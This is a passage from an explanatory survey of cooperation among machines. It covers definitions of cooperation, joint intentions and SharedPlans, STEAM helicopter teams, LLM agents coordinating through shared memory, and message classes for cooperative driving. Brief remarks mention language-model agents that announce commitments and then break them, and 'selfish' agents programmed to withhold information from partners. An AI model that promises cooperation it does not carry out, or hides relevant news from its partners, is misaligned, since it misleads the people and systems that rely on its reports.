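| **Bratman** | No | No | No | Only as part of a joint activity | No |
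| **Salomone-Sehr** | Probably, through the builders' purpose | No | No | Yes, if both towers serve one purpose | Yes, unless one exploits the other |
| **Hoc** | Hardly, robots avoid each other like walls | No | No | Yes, if it is trying to ease the other's work | Yes, if each adapts to the other |

The puck-gathering robots show a weakness in Doran's method, which is that the same behaviour can meet or fail its conditions for cooperation depending on the goal the observer assigns. Beckers and colleagues found that one robot could gather the pucks into a single heap, so that goal fails the common-goal condition, which requires a goal that no robot could achieve alone. But three robots finished sooner than one. If the observer instead assigns them the goal of making a single heap within the time that three robots need, no robot can achieve it alone, and the condition holds. The condition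 of mutual help may also hold, since a robot that adds to the largest heap advances the implicit goal of all the others.

Only Doran's definition counts the lorry's move as cooperation. The move serves the driver's own goal and also helps the car, so it meets the condition of mutual help, although the driver has not seen the car. A behavioural definition could exclude such accidents by counting the move as cooperation only if the lorry would not have moved without the car there. Norman is right that we cannot tell this from watching the lorry once. We could tell by watching it many times, with and without a car behind it, and engineers can run the same test on a robot in simulation.

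The surveyor example counts against Norman's view. Many useful arrangements between machines with different owners will be paid services like the surveyor's, and they raise most of the same practical problems as Norman's airline example, such as whether the other side will deliver on time. But Norman's distinction identifies a real difference. If the customer's design runs into trouble after the survey, a partner in the project has a reason to help, while a contractor who has been paid does not.

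The working definition of cooperation from the hospital example is close to Doran's, but it requires coordination, so it excludes the lorry driver and the unaware painters. It includes the surveyor and the robot that passes a brick because another robot needs it.

The panellists doubted that researchers would agree on one definition and expected several types of cooperation to emerge instead. Thirty years later, *Teaming Up with AI* uses the word in another sense, to refer to aligned incentives. For example, drivers coordinate by settling which side of the road to use, and they cooperate by keeping to it even when crossing over would let them overtake.

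### What an observer can check

Researchers can count instances of cooperation if they define it by behaviour. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) defines it as one agent's action enabling another to continue towards completing the task. The agents have to cross a grid in which coloured lasers kill any agent of a different colour that enters the beam. An agent of the same colour can safely block the beam so that the others can pass. The researchers draw a graph with time-stamped arrows from helpers to the agents they help, based on the record of a run. They also use a logic solver to determine whether the agents could win on a given layout without such help.

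Using this method, Molinghen and colleagues found that a shared reward does not guarantee cooperation. They trained agents with five learning algorithms and tested them on new layouts. All the agents reached their exits in up to 78.8% of runs on layouts that could be solved without help, but in at most 0.4% of runs on layouts that required it. Because individual agents still reached the exits at an average rate of up to 29% and earned rewards for doing so, the reward was a misleading measure of how well they cooperated. A shared reward removes conflicts of interest within a team, but agents that learn by trial and error may never discover what is best for all of them.

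Other researchers accept that commitment is part of cooperation but measure only its effects. In *Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents*, Wollstadt and Krüger require agents to commit to working jointly on interdependent subtasks in a way that makes each other's actions easier. Their measure is synergy, the information about the outcome that the agents' actions provide only when taken together. For example, if a gate opens only when exactly one of two agents presses a button, knowing what one agent did may give no information about whether the gate opens, but knowing what both did is enough to tell.

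Wollstadt and Krüger simulated two agents collecting food, some of which neither could collect alone. Synergy was higher for agents programmed to choose food that suited their combined strength than for agents that moved at random or always went to the nearest food. The difference grew as more of the food required both agents. This measure of synergy does not show whether the agents were committed to each other, so a pair that always happened to want the same food could also score well.

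### What a designer needs to know

A designer also has to predict what agents will do in situations that nobody has yet observed. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) provide a modern version of the unaware painters in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and one shared data store, which the instructions presented as a place for an agent's own intermediate results. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and neither could finish without a number that only the other could work out. No agent had any information that the others existed.

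With the model GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair succeeded. The successful agents meet both of Doran's conditions but not Norman's. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that their results do not establish that the agents intended to coordinate.

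The researchers then removed one ordinary instruction, to "check your workspace again before submitting". Joint success fell from 49 runs to one in the original set-up and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one. Most agents no longer saved their own half, and agents whose partner did save its half had either already finished or did not look at the store again. An observer who had watched fifty successful runs would have had no warning of this. Agents committed to a joint answer would have had a reason to keep looking for the missing half even without being told to check.

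Bratman's conditions are useful to a designer because they describe how agents will respond to change. An agent that meets them will adjust when its partner does something new (mutual responsiveness), revise its own plan if the two plans no longer fit (meshing subplans), and help when its partner gets into difficulty (commitment to mutual support). If B backed out of the passage to help A make its delivery, the hospital can expect B to do so again, and to look for another way to help if it cannot reverse. If B backed out because its battery was low, it will probably stand still when its battery is full.

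Agents without intentions can also withstand some changes. Beckers and colleagues report that when a puck-gathering robot broke down, the others treated it as an obstacle and soon collected any pucks it had been carrying. Nobody had to tell them about the breakdown or assign the broken robot's work to another. But when the researchers put a large plate and a saucer in the arena to see which would attract the final heap, the plate was on top of most of the pucks after five hours, and the robots were slowly pushing the saucer towards it.

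The choice therefore depends partly on how well the designer can foresee the conditions in which the agents will work. Fixed reactions may be enough in simple conditions, and they are easy to build. Where partners may change their plans or need unexpected help, agents need something that keeps them working towards the joint result after the original method fails.

### Can a machine intend to cooperate?

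The objection that machines have no real intentions, which Wooldridge and Jennings answered with McCarthy's test, also applies to Norman's and Bratman's definitions. If an intention requires a mind, or at least some understanding of what one is doing, machines can only imitate cooperation. *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of who should be liable when AI agents cause harm, takes a cautious position of this kind. It applies Bratman's conditions to people who work with AI agents, but claims only a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. It uses the conditions to identify where this apparent cooperation differs from real cooperation and who should be responsible for the resulting harm.

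The functional reply is that a state counts as an intention because of the part it plays in an agent's reasoning and behaviour. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Cohen and Levesque in defining intention as "choice with commitment". An intention shapes the agent's later plans, as in Bratman's example of the trip to Boston, and makes the agent keep track of whether its attempts are succeeding. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects, so a robot can expect to wear down its tyres while crossing the hospital without intending to. A machine can have states that play all these parts.

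Salomone-Sehr's description of intentions could also apply to machines, since it covers states that are "mental or otherwise". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly describes agency in AI systems without requiring human-like mental states.

The reply does not show that every machine has intentions. A puck-gathering robot stores no choice that could conflict with another, and it does not check whether the heap is growing. It keeps working after all the pucks are in one heap because it cannot detect that the job is finished. The hospital's robot A, which plans the rest of its trip around the passage, does have intentions in the functional sense.

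An agent can be committed to its own part of a task without being committed to the joint activity. To test whether a robot also intends to act together with a partner, engineers can change the partner's situation, for example by blocking its route or weakening its motor, and see whether the robot changes its own plan to help.

The same test applies to what machines say. A language model can produce the sentence "I will do my part" without having any state that makes it more likely to do its part. Someone who accepts the functional reply can agree with *Acting with AI* that a partner who relies on a sentence like that is under an illusion. But if the system still does its part when circumstances change, its partner can rely on it in planning, whether or not the system experiences anything.

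## What do joint intentions and shared plans require?

Robot B waited at an empty hospital passage because robot A had dropped its plan to cross and sent no message. An agent with only an ordinary intention has no duty to tell others when that intention ends. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed two theories of what agents need beyond individual intentions to cooperate. The theory of joint intentions specifies the duties team members have to each other when one of them learns something about their goal. The theory of SharedPlans covers what they must agree on, and intend for each other, while they work out how to reach the goal.

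### A convoy of two cars

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs, but they are not a team. In the convoy, one driver leads and another follows until the follower knows the way home.

A convoy can break up even if each driver intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. A leader who realises that they don't know where the follower lives has to give up the intention, and can then simply speed away. A follower who recognises a street, and so knows the way from there, can pull over to enjoy the scenery.

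The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that either could. When the leader makes a turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way. A follower who foresees this mistake will be reluctant to stop. So besides knowing the other's intentions, each driver needs to know what the other will do after dropping one.

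### The joint persistent goal

An individual's persistent goal lasts until they believe it is achieved, impossible or pointless. The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to replace belief with mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

This definition fails when one agent privately discovers that the goal is impossible. That agent must stop wanting the goal at once, but the definition requires both agents to keep wanting it until they mutually believe that it is impossible. Letting them drop the goal as soon as they are unsure of each other would be no better, since that is how the convoy broke up.

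Levesque and colleagues solved the problem with what they call a weak goal. Agent x has p as a weak goal, relative to its partner y, in any of three cases:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

Agents x and y have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for the reason q, if they meet three conditions:

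1. They mutually believe that p is false at present.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

In symbols, this is

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL[MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

where MB stands for mutual belief, MG for the mutual goal in the second condition, WMG for the mutually believed weak goals in the third, and □¬p for "p will never be true".

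Under the first condition, the agents cannot commit to a goal they think they have already achieved. The second requires both agents to want it. The third lets each agent assume that its partner is either still pursuing the goal or trying to report why it has stopped.

The reason q allows for goals that become pointless, such as delivering a parcel that nobody wants any more. The 1990 definition of a weak goal does not cover an agent that privately discovers that its goal has become pointless. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) gives a version that does, so an agent must also make this discovery known.

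A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to complete some action, with the agents mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

### The duty to inform

A duty to inform follows from the third condition, even though the definition contains no rule about messages. Suppose that x privately discovers that p is impossible. It stops wanting p, so the joint persistent goal no longer holds. But x and y do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible, so the third condition keeps their weak goals in force. A weak goal has three cases. The first no longer fits x, because x cannot want what it believes impossible, and the second does not fit because x does not believe that p is true. That leaves the third case, so x must want the two of them to mutually believe that p is impossible, and must keep wanting this until they do.

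The same reasoning applies if x finds that p has already been achieved. Levesque and colleagues prove both results, assuming that x does not change its mind about p. Since agents usually reach mutual belief by communicating, x's commitment to the goal turns into a commitment to report on it.

The other agent has to keep working until the two agents reach mutual belief, even if it suspects that x has given up. It may waste some effort, but it can count on x to tell it when the work becomes futile. If agents quit whenever they had doubts, the joint activity would collapse. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes this as a trade: agents accept some overhead in exchange for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

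In a joint intention, an agent's commitment to do its part depends on the other agent. If two agents intend to lift a piano together and one finds that its partner can't lift, it may refuse to lift, because lifting alone would be useless.

The theory also doesn't help an agent judge whether its partner is sincere. If either agent is suspicious of the other's goals, they lack the mutual belief that a joint commitment requires. This is a problem for machines with different owners, and for language-model agents that announce commitments and then break them.

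### A search with and without the duty

Suppose robots A and B are looking for a missing infusion pump on a ward with 40 rooms. Each takes 20 rooms and needs a minute per room. Their goal is that at least one of them finds the pump, and A finds it in its sixth room.

Suppose A has no duty to inform B. When A finds the pump, it takes it to a nurse and goes off to recharge without telling B. B searches its remaining 14 rooms. Because it would have heard nothing whether A had succeeded, failed or given up, B searches A's 20 rooms as well, and then reports that the pump is not on the ward. B has wasted 34 minutes, and its report may lead somebody to buy a new pump.

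With the duty, A must still inform B after finding the pump, because B does not know it has been found. A sends a message, B acknowledges it, and both stop searching after about six minutes. If no acknowledgement arrives, A sends the message again. A would also have to tell B if it learned that another hospital had borrowed the pump, or that the nurse no longer needed one.

The duty also lets B learn from A's silence. If B has heard nothing after ten minutes, it can infer that A is still looking and carry on with its own rooms. But this inference can be wrong, because A may have broken down and be unable to report anything.

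### SharedPlans

Agents can have a joint persistent goal without agreeing on how to reach it. For example, two robots might share the goal of clearing a blocked corridor but keep moving the same bed back and forth, because each is trying to take it to a different end of the corridor.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, include the method in their theory. Their main example is two cooks, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make a lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. For a group to have a collaborative plan, its members need four things:

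- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions that together make up the whole
- individual intentions that the group perform the whole action
- individual intentions that their partners succeed in their parts
- plans for the smaller actions, which may belong to one agent or to several.

A SharedPlan can itself contain SharedPlans, as the plan for dinner contains one for the dessert. Kate and Dan both have to know how they will make the dessert, but Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe for lasagne, only that he has a way to make it.

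The third item depends on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetiser, so she has to choose a recipe, find the ingredients and start cooking. She can't intend to make Dan's lasagne in this way, but she can intend that he succeed in making it. This gives her a reason to leave the only large pan free when he needs it, to warn him that the oven is faulty, or to help. The distinction partly answers Hoffman's doubt that one agent can intend another's actions, because Kate intends an outcome that depends on Dan but acts on that intention only by doing things that are up to her.

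Most SharedPlans are partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having found a recipe, or nobody may have agreed to buy the wine. The agents fill in such gaps later, often while carrying out other parts of the plan. Tambe notes that in a changing environment a team may never have a full SharedPlan, in which every detail is settled. Grosz and Hunsberger (2006) point out in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* that partners also have to coordinate any changes to their group intentions, so Dan can't replace the dessert without consulting Kate.

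Grosz and Kraus also allow for contracting, as when the cooks hire someone else to make the dessert. Norman's paid surveyor could therefore have a role in a SharedPlan without being a partner.

SharedPlans can also produce a duty to inform, but it takes more steps of reasoning. Suppose the cooks can't start the dessert until both know the lasagne is out of the oven, and Kate takes it out while Dan is in another room. Kate intends that they make the dessert and sees that Dan needs this information, so she tells him. A joint intention to bake the lasagne would have obliged her to report that it was done, without this extra reasoning. But because Kate intends that Dan succeed, SharedPlans can also lead her to tell him other useful facts, such as how hot the oven still is.

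### Joint responsibility in an electricity network

In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, Jennings (1992) tested a version of joint intentions on fault diagnosis in an electricity network, using a scenario based on a real system in northern Spain. Agents in an earlier program already exchanged information and requests, but they became uncoordinated when anything unexpected happened. They kept working towards goals that another agent knew were obsolete, dropped requests without telling the requester, and waited for results from tasks that others had abandoned.

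Jennings's model, joint responsibility, commits agents to an agreed plan as well as to a goal. Jennings, in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*, lists seven reasons for dropping the commitment. Three concern the goal, which may be achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. The other four concern the plan:

- The result of a step is already available.
- The agreed actions do not lead to the desired result.
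- An agent cannot carry out one of the actions.
- An agent has not carried out one of the actions.

An agent that finds any of these reasons must tell the other agents. The kind of reason matters because a team whose plan has failed may still be able to reach its goal in another way.

In a program called GRATE*, Jennings gave three agents the joint task of diagnosing a fault. One looked for the faulty equipment, another worked out which area had lost power, and a third monitored the network. The task took 68 cycles of simulated time. Jennings compared three communities of agents. Responsible agents followed the model. Selfish agents made joint plans in the same way, but one that discovered a problem stopped work without telling the others. Agents in the third community, which Jennings called implicit, made no joint plans but sent each other any data they thought the others could use.

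Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of cycles agents kept working after something had made their work pointless. Averaged over 100 runs at each level of risk, responsible agents wasted significantly less effort than the others, and their advantage grew as problems became more likely. Selfish agents unsurprisingly wasted the most, since Jennings had programmed them to withhold news that would have led the others to stop.

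The implicit community is a more useful comparison because its agents shared information freely. When the monitoring agent found that a fault had been only temporary, it told the others because they had an interest in the state of the network, and they stopped as promptly as responsible agents did. But when the diagnosing agent found that it had too little data for a diagnosis, it had no result to send, and the monitoring agent would have waited forever if Jennings had not added a limit of 80 cycles. In these tests, sharing information worked as well as joint commitment when the reason to stop was a change in the network, but it failed when a partner could not finish its work.

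Responsible agents took longer to start because they first had to negotiate who would do what and when. When messages took one cycle to arrive, the responsible agents began at cycle 19 and the first implicit agent began at cycle 7. When messages took 15 cycles, the responsible agents began at cycle 131 and the first implicit agent still began at cycle 7. Jennings attributes the delay to the negotiation procedure and suggests that designers could settle more of the plan in advance. The responsible agents needed hardly any extra computing except when Jennings severely limited the computing available. But the measure of wasted effort counted only work on the diagnosis, so it left out the effort they spent on messages.

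### STEAM

Tambe applied joint intentions to larger teams, mostly teams of simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system. Programmers had first written separate rules for each situation in which the pilots had to coordinate. As missions became more complex, the pilots failed in ways nobody had foreseen. In one case, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

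Tambe replaced these rules with a general model of teamwork called STEAM. Its agents form a joint intention for the whole mission and others for the parts that involve the team or a smaller group, much as a SharedPlan contains other plans. To start a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request and waits for every member to confirm. This procedure draws on Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, which treats messages as ways to build, maintain and disband teams. An agent must update the team's shared beliefs before ending the activity, so the commander can no longer leave without telling the others.

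STEAM also handles agents that cannot report their own failure. The designer specifies whether an activity needs every role or only some. If the scout crashes, the others see that an essential role is empty and look for a replacement. If they find none, they return to base instead of waiting.

A general model can also save work in a new domain. Tambe reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for a second set of helicopter missions, in which escorts protected transport aircraft, and 110 of them for simulated football. The software pilots took part successfully in about ten training exercises, and human pilots judged their performance favourably.

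### When is a message worth its cost?

If agents announce the start and end of every joint activity, they send a great many messages. Tambe's remedy is to weigh the cost of a message against the expected cost of leaving it out. Let B be the benefit of ending the activity in good order, C the cost of a message, M the penalty if the team becomes uncoordinated, and τ the probability that the others don't already know the fact in question. An agent that sends the message can expect B − C, and one that stays silent can expect B − τM. It should therefore send the message only if

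τM > C.

Suppose sending a message about the missing pump is equivalent to losing one minute, and leaving B uninformed would waste 34 minutes. If B is at the other end of the ward, the probability that it doesn't know may be 0.95. The expected loss from silence is then about 32 minutes, so A should send the message. If B was beside A when A picked up the pump, the probability may be only 0.02. The expected loss is then less than a minute, and A can stay silent.

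An agent may also be unsure whether an event really ends the activity, and a false alarm is itself a nuisance. Let δ be the probability that the event does end it, and N the cost of a false alarm. The rule becomes

δτM > C + (1 − δ)N.

If this condition fails, the agent can still send a milder message that something threatens the activity, which doesn't tell the others to stop.

Tambe compared helicopter teams that used this approach with cautious teams, which always communicated, and reckless teams, which communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. The cautious teams completed their missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six or seven agents, they could not run in real time on the computer used for the tests. In one set of missions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to its position because an agent did not send a message that the others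 were unlikely to know the content of, as the penalty for miscoordination was only medium.

Another reckless team completed a transport mission with only one or two messages. The team using Tambe's rule sent far more, which suggests that the rule could have been more selective. But when Tambe delayed the transport helicopters, the reckless team performed badly, while the team using his rule coped.

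STEAM's estimates are crude, since it rates probabilities and costs only as low, medium or high, and its designers supply the costs. Tambe argues that selective communication is consistent with the theory of joint intentions, which requires agents to seek mutual belief but not necessarily to send messages. That is true where the agents can see the same events. But an agent that stays silent because its partner probably knows something accepts a risk that the original definition does not allow.

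### Unreliable channels

If messages can get lost, agents may never reach mutual belief. When A reports that it has found the pump, it doesn't know whether B has received the message. Once B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B received the report, but B doesn't know that A knows. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would have the same problem. Each message that arrives adds one level of belief about belief, and mutual belief requires infinitely many levels.

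Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. They suggest partly avoiding the problem by including an expiry date in the reason q. If all the agents have accurate clocks and know the date, they can all tell when the commitment has ended without sending messages.

In STEAM, a leader repeats its request if the others do not reply in time, but Tambe leaves the general problem for future work. The rule for weighing messages also assumes that every message arrives.

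How much this matters depends on the task. In the search, B needs to know that A has found the pump, and A needs to know that B knows. Further levels of belief would not change what either robot does. If one message in ten is lost at random and A sends its message three times, B will miss all three only once in a thousand times. If A and B are about to lift a piano together, more levels matter, because each should lift only if it expects the other to lift too. Repeating messages makes it less likely that one robot will lift alone, but cannot rule it out.

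### When is help worth its cost?

Agents that intend their partners to succeed have a reason to help them, but helping uses resources and may turn out to be unnecessary. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) extended SharedPlans with rules for deciding when to do something for a partner, tell it something or ask it something.

In their example, Alice is cooking the main course and Bob the appetiser when Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. Alice doesn't know what Bob is making, and the main course may spoil if Alice goes to find out. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that Bob is using mushrooms, and that changing the appetiser would then make the dinner worth 50 points more. Telling Bob has an expected benefit of 35 points, so Alice should tell Bob if the interruption would lose 20 points. If the probability were 0.3, the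 expected benefit would be 15 points and Alice should keep cooking.

To make such calculations, an agent needs to estimate which of many possible plans its partner is following. Kamar and colleagues represent these plans as a tree. Some branches are alternatives, each with a probability, and others are parts of a plan that must all be carried out. The tree takes much less space than a list of every complete plan. With three recipes for each action, three parts in each recipe and three levels of detail, there are on the order of 3²⁷ complete plans, or more than seven trillion, while the tree's size is on the order of 9³, or 729.

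STEAM's designers had to supply the penalty for miscoordination, but Kamar's agents calculate the value of a message from how it would change the partner's plan. They evaluate helpful actions the same way, and perform them if they expect a net benefit to the group. To decide whether to ask a question, an agent works out how each possible answer would change its own plan, and weights the benefit of each answer by its probability.

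Kamar and colleagues tested the rules over 500 games on a board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player had to give up a chip of the same colour. Reaching the main goal earned 100 points and each lesser goal 10. One player could see hidden traps and could give its partner chips or warn it about the traps, at a cost. Each player's score depended on the other's success.

Players that used the rule for giving chips scored higher on average than players that gave chips at random or never gave any, but when the helper was unsure which chips its partner had, the advantage over never giving chips was not always statistically significant. Players that used the rules for telling and asking did at least as well as players that always reported traps and players that never communicated, whatever the penalty for sending a message.

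If the player who could see the traps knew which chips its partner had, it was better for that player to volunteer information, because it could judge which traps mattered. Asking worked as well or better when traps often changed position, although a question and its answer may take twice as much communication as a single report. The rules also depend on good estimates. Kamar and colleagues point out that an agent that overestimates how often the world changes will ask needlessly, while one that expects no change will fail to ask when it should.

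## What should machines tell each other?

Kamar and colleagues' rules help an agent decide whether a particular message is worth sending. Before an agent can use such rules, its designers have to decide what kinds of message agents can send and what a receiver should do with each kind. For road vehicles, designers usually start with J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (current edition 2025), from SAE International, which writes technical standards for vehicle engineers.

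J3216 has four classes. In class A, road users share their status, and in class B their intentions. In class C they seek agreement on a plan, and in class D one of them directs another. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Glossary*, each class involves more cooperation than the one before. SAE International uses the word cooperation for all four, even for a car that only broadcasts its position. By the definition from the hospital example, that car is sharing information, and cooperation begins only when a receiver changes its behavior to help.

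### Two cars and one merge point

Suppose one car is on a slip road and another is on the motorway, both driving at the speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The merging car is 150 metres from the point where the lanes join, and the motorway car is 160 metres from it. If neither changes speed, they will arrive after 6.0 and 6.4 seconds, only 0.4 seconds apart.

A safe gap is 1.5 seconds. If the motorway car goes second, it must arrive at 7.5 seconds, averaging about 21.3 m/s. If the merging car goes second, it must arrive at 7.9 seconds, averaging 19 m/s.

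| Who gives way | Merging car arrives | Motorway car arrives | Gap | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 s | 6.4 s | 0.4 s | none |
| Both | 7.9 s | 7.5 s | 0.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Merging car | 7.9 s | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Motorway car | 6.0 s | 7.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.1 s |

It is best for the motorway car to give way. If both do, they lose the most time and are still 0.4 seconds apart.

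### Class A: status

In a European taxonomy that follows the 2021 edition of J3216, FAME's entry *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) sums up this class as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The sender describes itself and the traffic around it. Receivers may use or ignore the information, so pedestrians and human drivers can take part too.

In the merge, each car can use status messages to calculate that the two will arrive 0.4 seconds apart, but not to predict how the other will respond. If both brake to make room, their status messages will show this after a second or two. Each car may then interpret the other's braking as yielding and speed up again, which recreates the original conflict.

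A convention can prevent this. Traffic law usually gives priority to the car on the motorway, so the merging car gives way. Giving way is safe but takes 0.8 seconds longer than the best plan, and if the merging car brakes steadily all the way, it will join the motorway at only 13 m/s.

### Class B: intentions

In class B, a car sends its own planned actions, and receivers are again free to use the information or not. The cars can now determine for certain whether there is a conflict. There is none if, for example, the motorway car is about to change lanes. If the motorway car announces that it will arrive at 7.5 seconds, the merging car can keep going.

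But if both cars detect the conflict and announce new plans at the same moment, the new arrival times may be 7.9 and 7.5 seconds, and the conflict remains. A class B message describes only what the sender will do, so the merging car cannot use one to ask for a gap.

Sharing intentions still helps when cars can ask each other to make room. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated lane changes on a motorway with three lanes in each direction. (V2X, "vehicle to everything", is radio communication between vehicles and whatever is around them.) A car that needed a gap asked the car beside it to slow down. When cars predicted each other's movements from position and speed, 57% of the agreed lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When they shared their intentions, 85% and 79% succeeded.

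These figures are probably close to the most that sharing intentions could achieve. The simulated cars broadcast their planned paths, but the simulation did not use the content of those messages to make predictions. It predicted each car's path with the same model that moved the cars, so the predictions were nearly perfect. The cars that shared intentions also considered all traffic up to 500 metres ahead, whereas the others considered only their nearest neighbours and assumed they would keep a constant speed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from looking further ahead.

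### Class C: agreement

In an intention message, a machine tells others what it plans to do. In an agreement-seeking message, it can also propose what the receiver should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) requires that participants have the ability and the authority to agree on a plan. A conventional car with a radio has neither, because its driver decides what it does, so class C planning excludes such cars.

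The merging car can now ask the motorway car to arrive at 7.5 seconds or later. If the motorway car accepts, both know which line of the table they are following. If it refuses, the merging car gives way.

A partner that accepts a plan may still fail to follow it. FAME's entry allows for this and requires every participant to drive competently whatever the others do. The merging car therefore needs a fallback. If the motorway car accepts but doesn't slow down, the merging car can still merge behind it without braking harder than 3 m/s², as long as the merging car starts braking within about 2.3 seconds. It would then join the motorway at only 8 m/s.

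Deng, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiation*, work out when a merging car needs an agreement with another car. It needs one if it can go first only with the other car's help, but not if it can go first however the other car drives. They simulated a junction without traffic lights, where one car was creeping forward 10 metres short of the shared area and another, with right of way, was 110 metres away and approaching at 17.9 m/s. Both cars had cleared the junction after 11.7 seconds when the creeping car waited, 9.13 seconds when they began to negotiate after 3 seconds, and 6.43 seconds when they began after 1.3 seconds.

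Deng and colleagues argue that status and intentions would not have been enough here, because the first car would still have had to wait. That is true only if the car with right of way never slows down on its own. A car programmed to make room whenever this saves time overall could do so using only the other car's intention.

### Class D: direction

In class D, one party directs another to do something specific. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) gives transport authorities and the control centres of vehicle fleets as examples of who may do this. The receiver need not be willing, because the parties have a prior understanding that it will obey such commands in certain circumstances. The receiver must control its own movements, which again rules out a car with a human driver.

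A roadside controller could order the merging car to arrive at 6.0 seconds and the motorway car at 7.5. It could also allow for a third car close behind the motorway car, which the two cars might overlook. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes how such a merge could work and how to test it in simulation or on a track.

The plan depends on vehicles following orders, so a single vehicle that cannot receive them may disrupt it. Deng, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) point out that central coordination requires control over everyone in traffic, which limits where it can be used.

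European engineers have proposed a weaker form, in which the receiving vehicle's own software makes the final decision. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) examines the four classes in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). Class D is for critical situations, such as clearing a path for an ambulance or recovering a stolen car, and the sender needs special permission from an authority. But each receiving vehicle first checks the message, and the joint action starts only after the vehicles it needs have accepted.

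### From a request to an agreement

Engineers have turned class C into two quite different procedures. The American one is J3186, published as SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). A car asks for a stretch of road at a particular time and states what each participant should do. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe a working version for two cars. They tested it on lane changes, but applied to the merge it would go as follows:

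1. Both cars broadcast their intentions at least once a second.
2. The merging car sends a request every tenth of a second. It identifies both cars and gives the time by which it intends to finish.
3. The motorway car either sends a response, which means yes, or goes on broadcasting its ordinary intentions, which means no.
4. The merging car sends a confirmation, so that the motorway car knows its answer has arrived.
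5. The motorway car slows down and reports its progress every tenth of a second. The merging car moves over only once the gap is there.

If the cars have not agreed within one second, the request expires. If the manoeuvre is still unfinished three seconds after the intended time, both cars abandon it.

SAE International also allows cancellation but lets implementers decide when to use it. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues programmed the requesting car to cancel as soon as it no longer had a reason to change lanes. The other car then stopped making room and confirmed this within a tenth of a second. This applies the duty to inform from the theory of joint intentions. The same duty would have saved robot B from waiting at the empty passage.

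In their simulations, cancelling halved the time cars spent on failed manoeuvres. In medium and dense traffic, cars could therefore start 20–30% more manoeuvres, but the number that succeeded rose by only 5–7%, and not at every density. Many of the extra attempts were cancelled too. Telling a partner promptly that a plan has failed lets the partner do other things, but it doesn't improve the next plan.

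In ETSI's procedure, a car's reference trajectory is the path it currently plans to drive, and its requested trajectory is the path it would drive if another car made room. If two cars' reference trajectories conflict, the car with lower priority under traffic law has to change its own, though the other car may choose to change instead.

In the merge, the merging car would broadcast a reference trajectory that reaches the merge point at 7.9 seconds and a requested one that reaches it at 6.0. If the motorway car is willing to help, it changes its own reference trajectory to arrive at 7.5 seconds. The merging car takes this change as agreement and adopts its requested trajectory. If the motorway car does not respond, the merging car can safely follow its original reference trajectory. The weakness is that the merging car cannot tell whether the motorway car refused, did not receive the request,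 or cannot understand such requests.

ETSI describes several additions to this design. Cars could explicitly accept or refuse requests, and a car that detects another in difficulty could offer help before being asked. Each trajectory could also carry a cost between −1, for the best path the car could take if all others made way, and +1, for the worst path it would accept to help another car. A merging car that would gain a lot could then show this to a motorway car that would lose little.

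### Trials and deployment

There is much less evidence from real vehicles than from simulations. *Negotiation of Cooperative Maneuvers* reports test drives in which two automated cars with different hardware and software negotiated a lane change by radio in an urban setting. The drives show that two differently built systems can reach an agreement and carry it out, but not how often they would do so in ordinary traffic.

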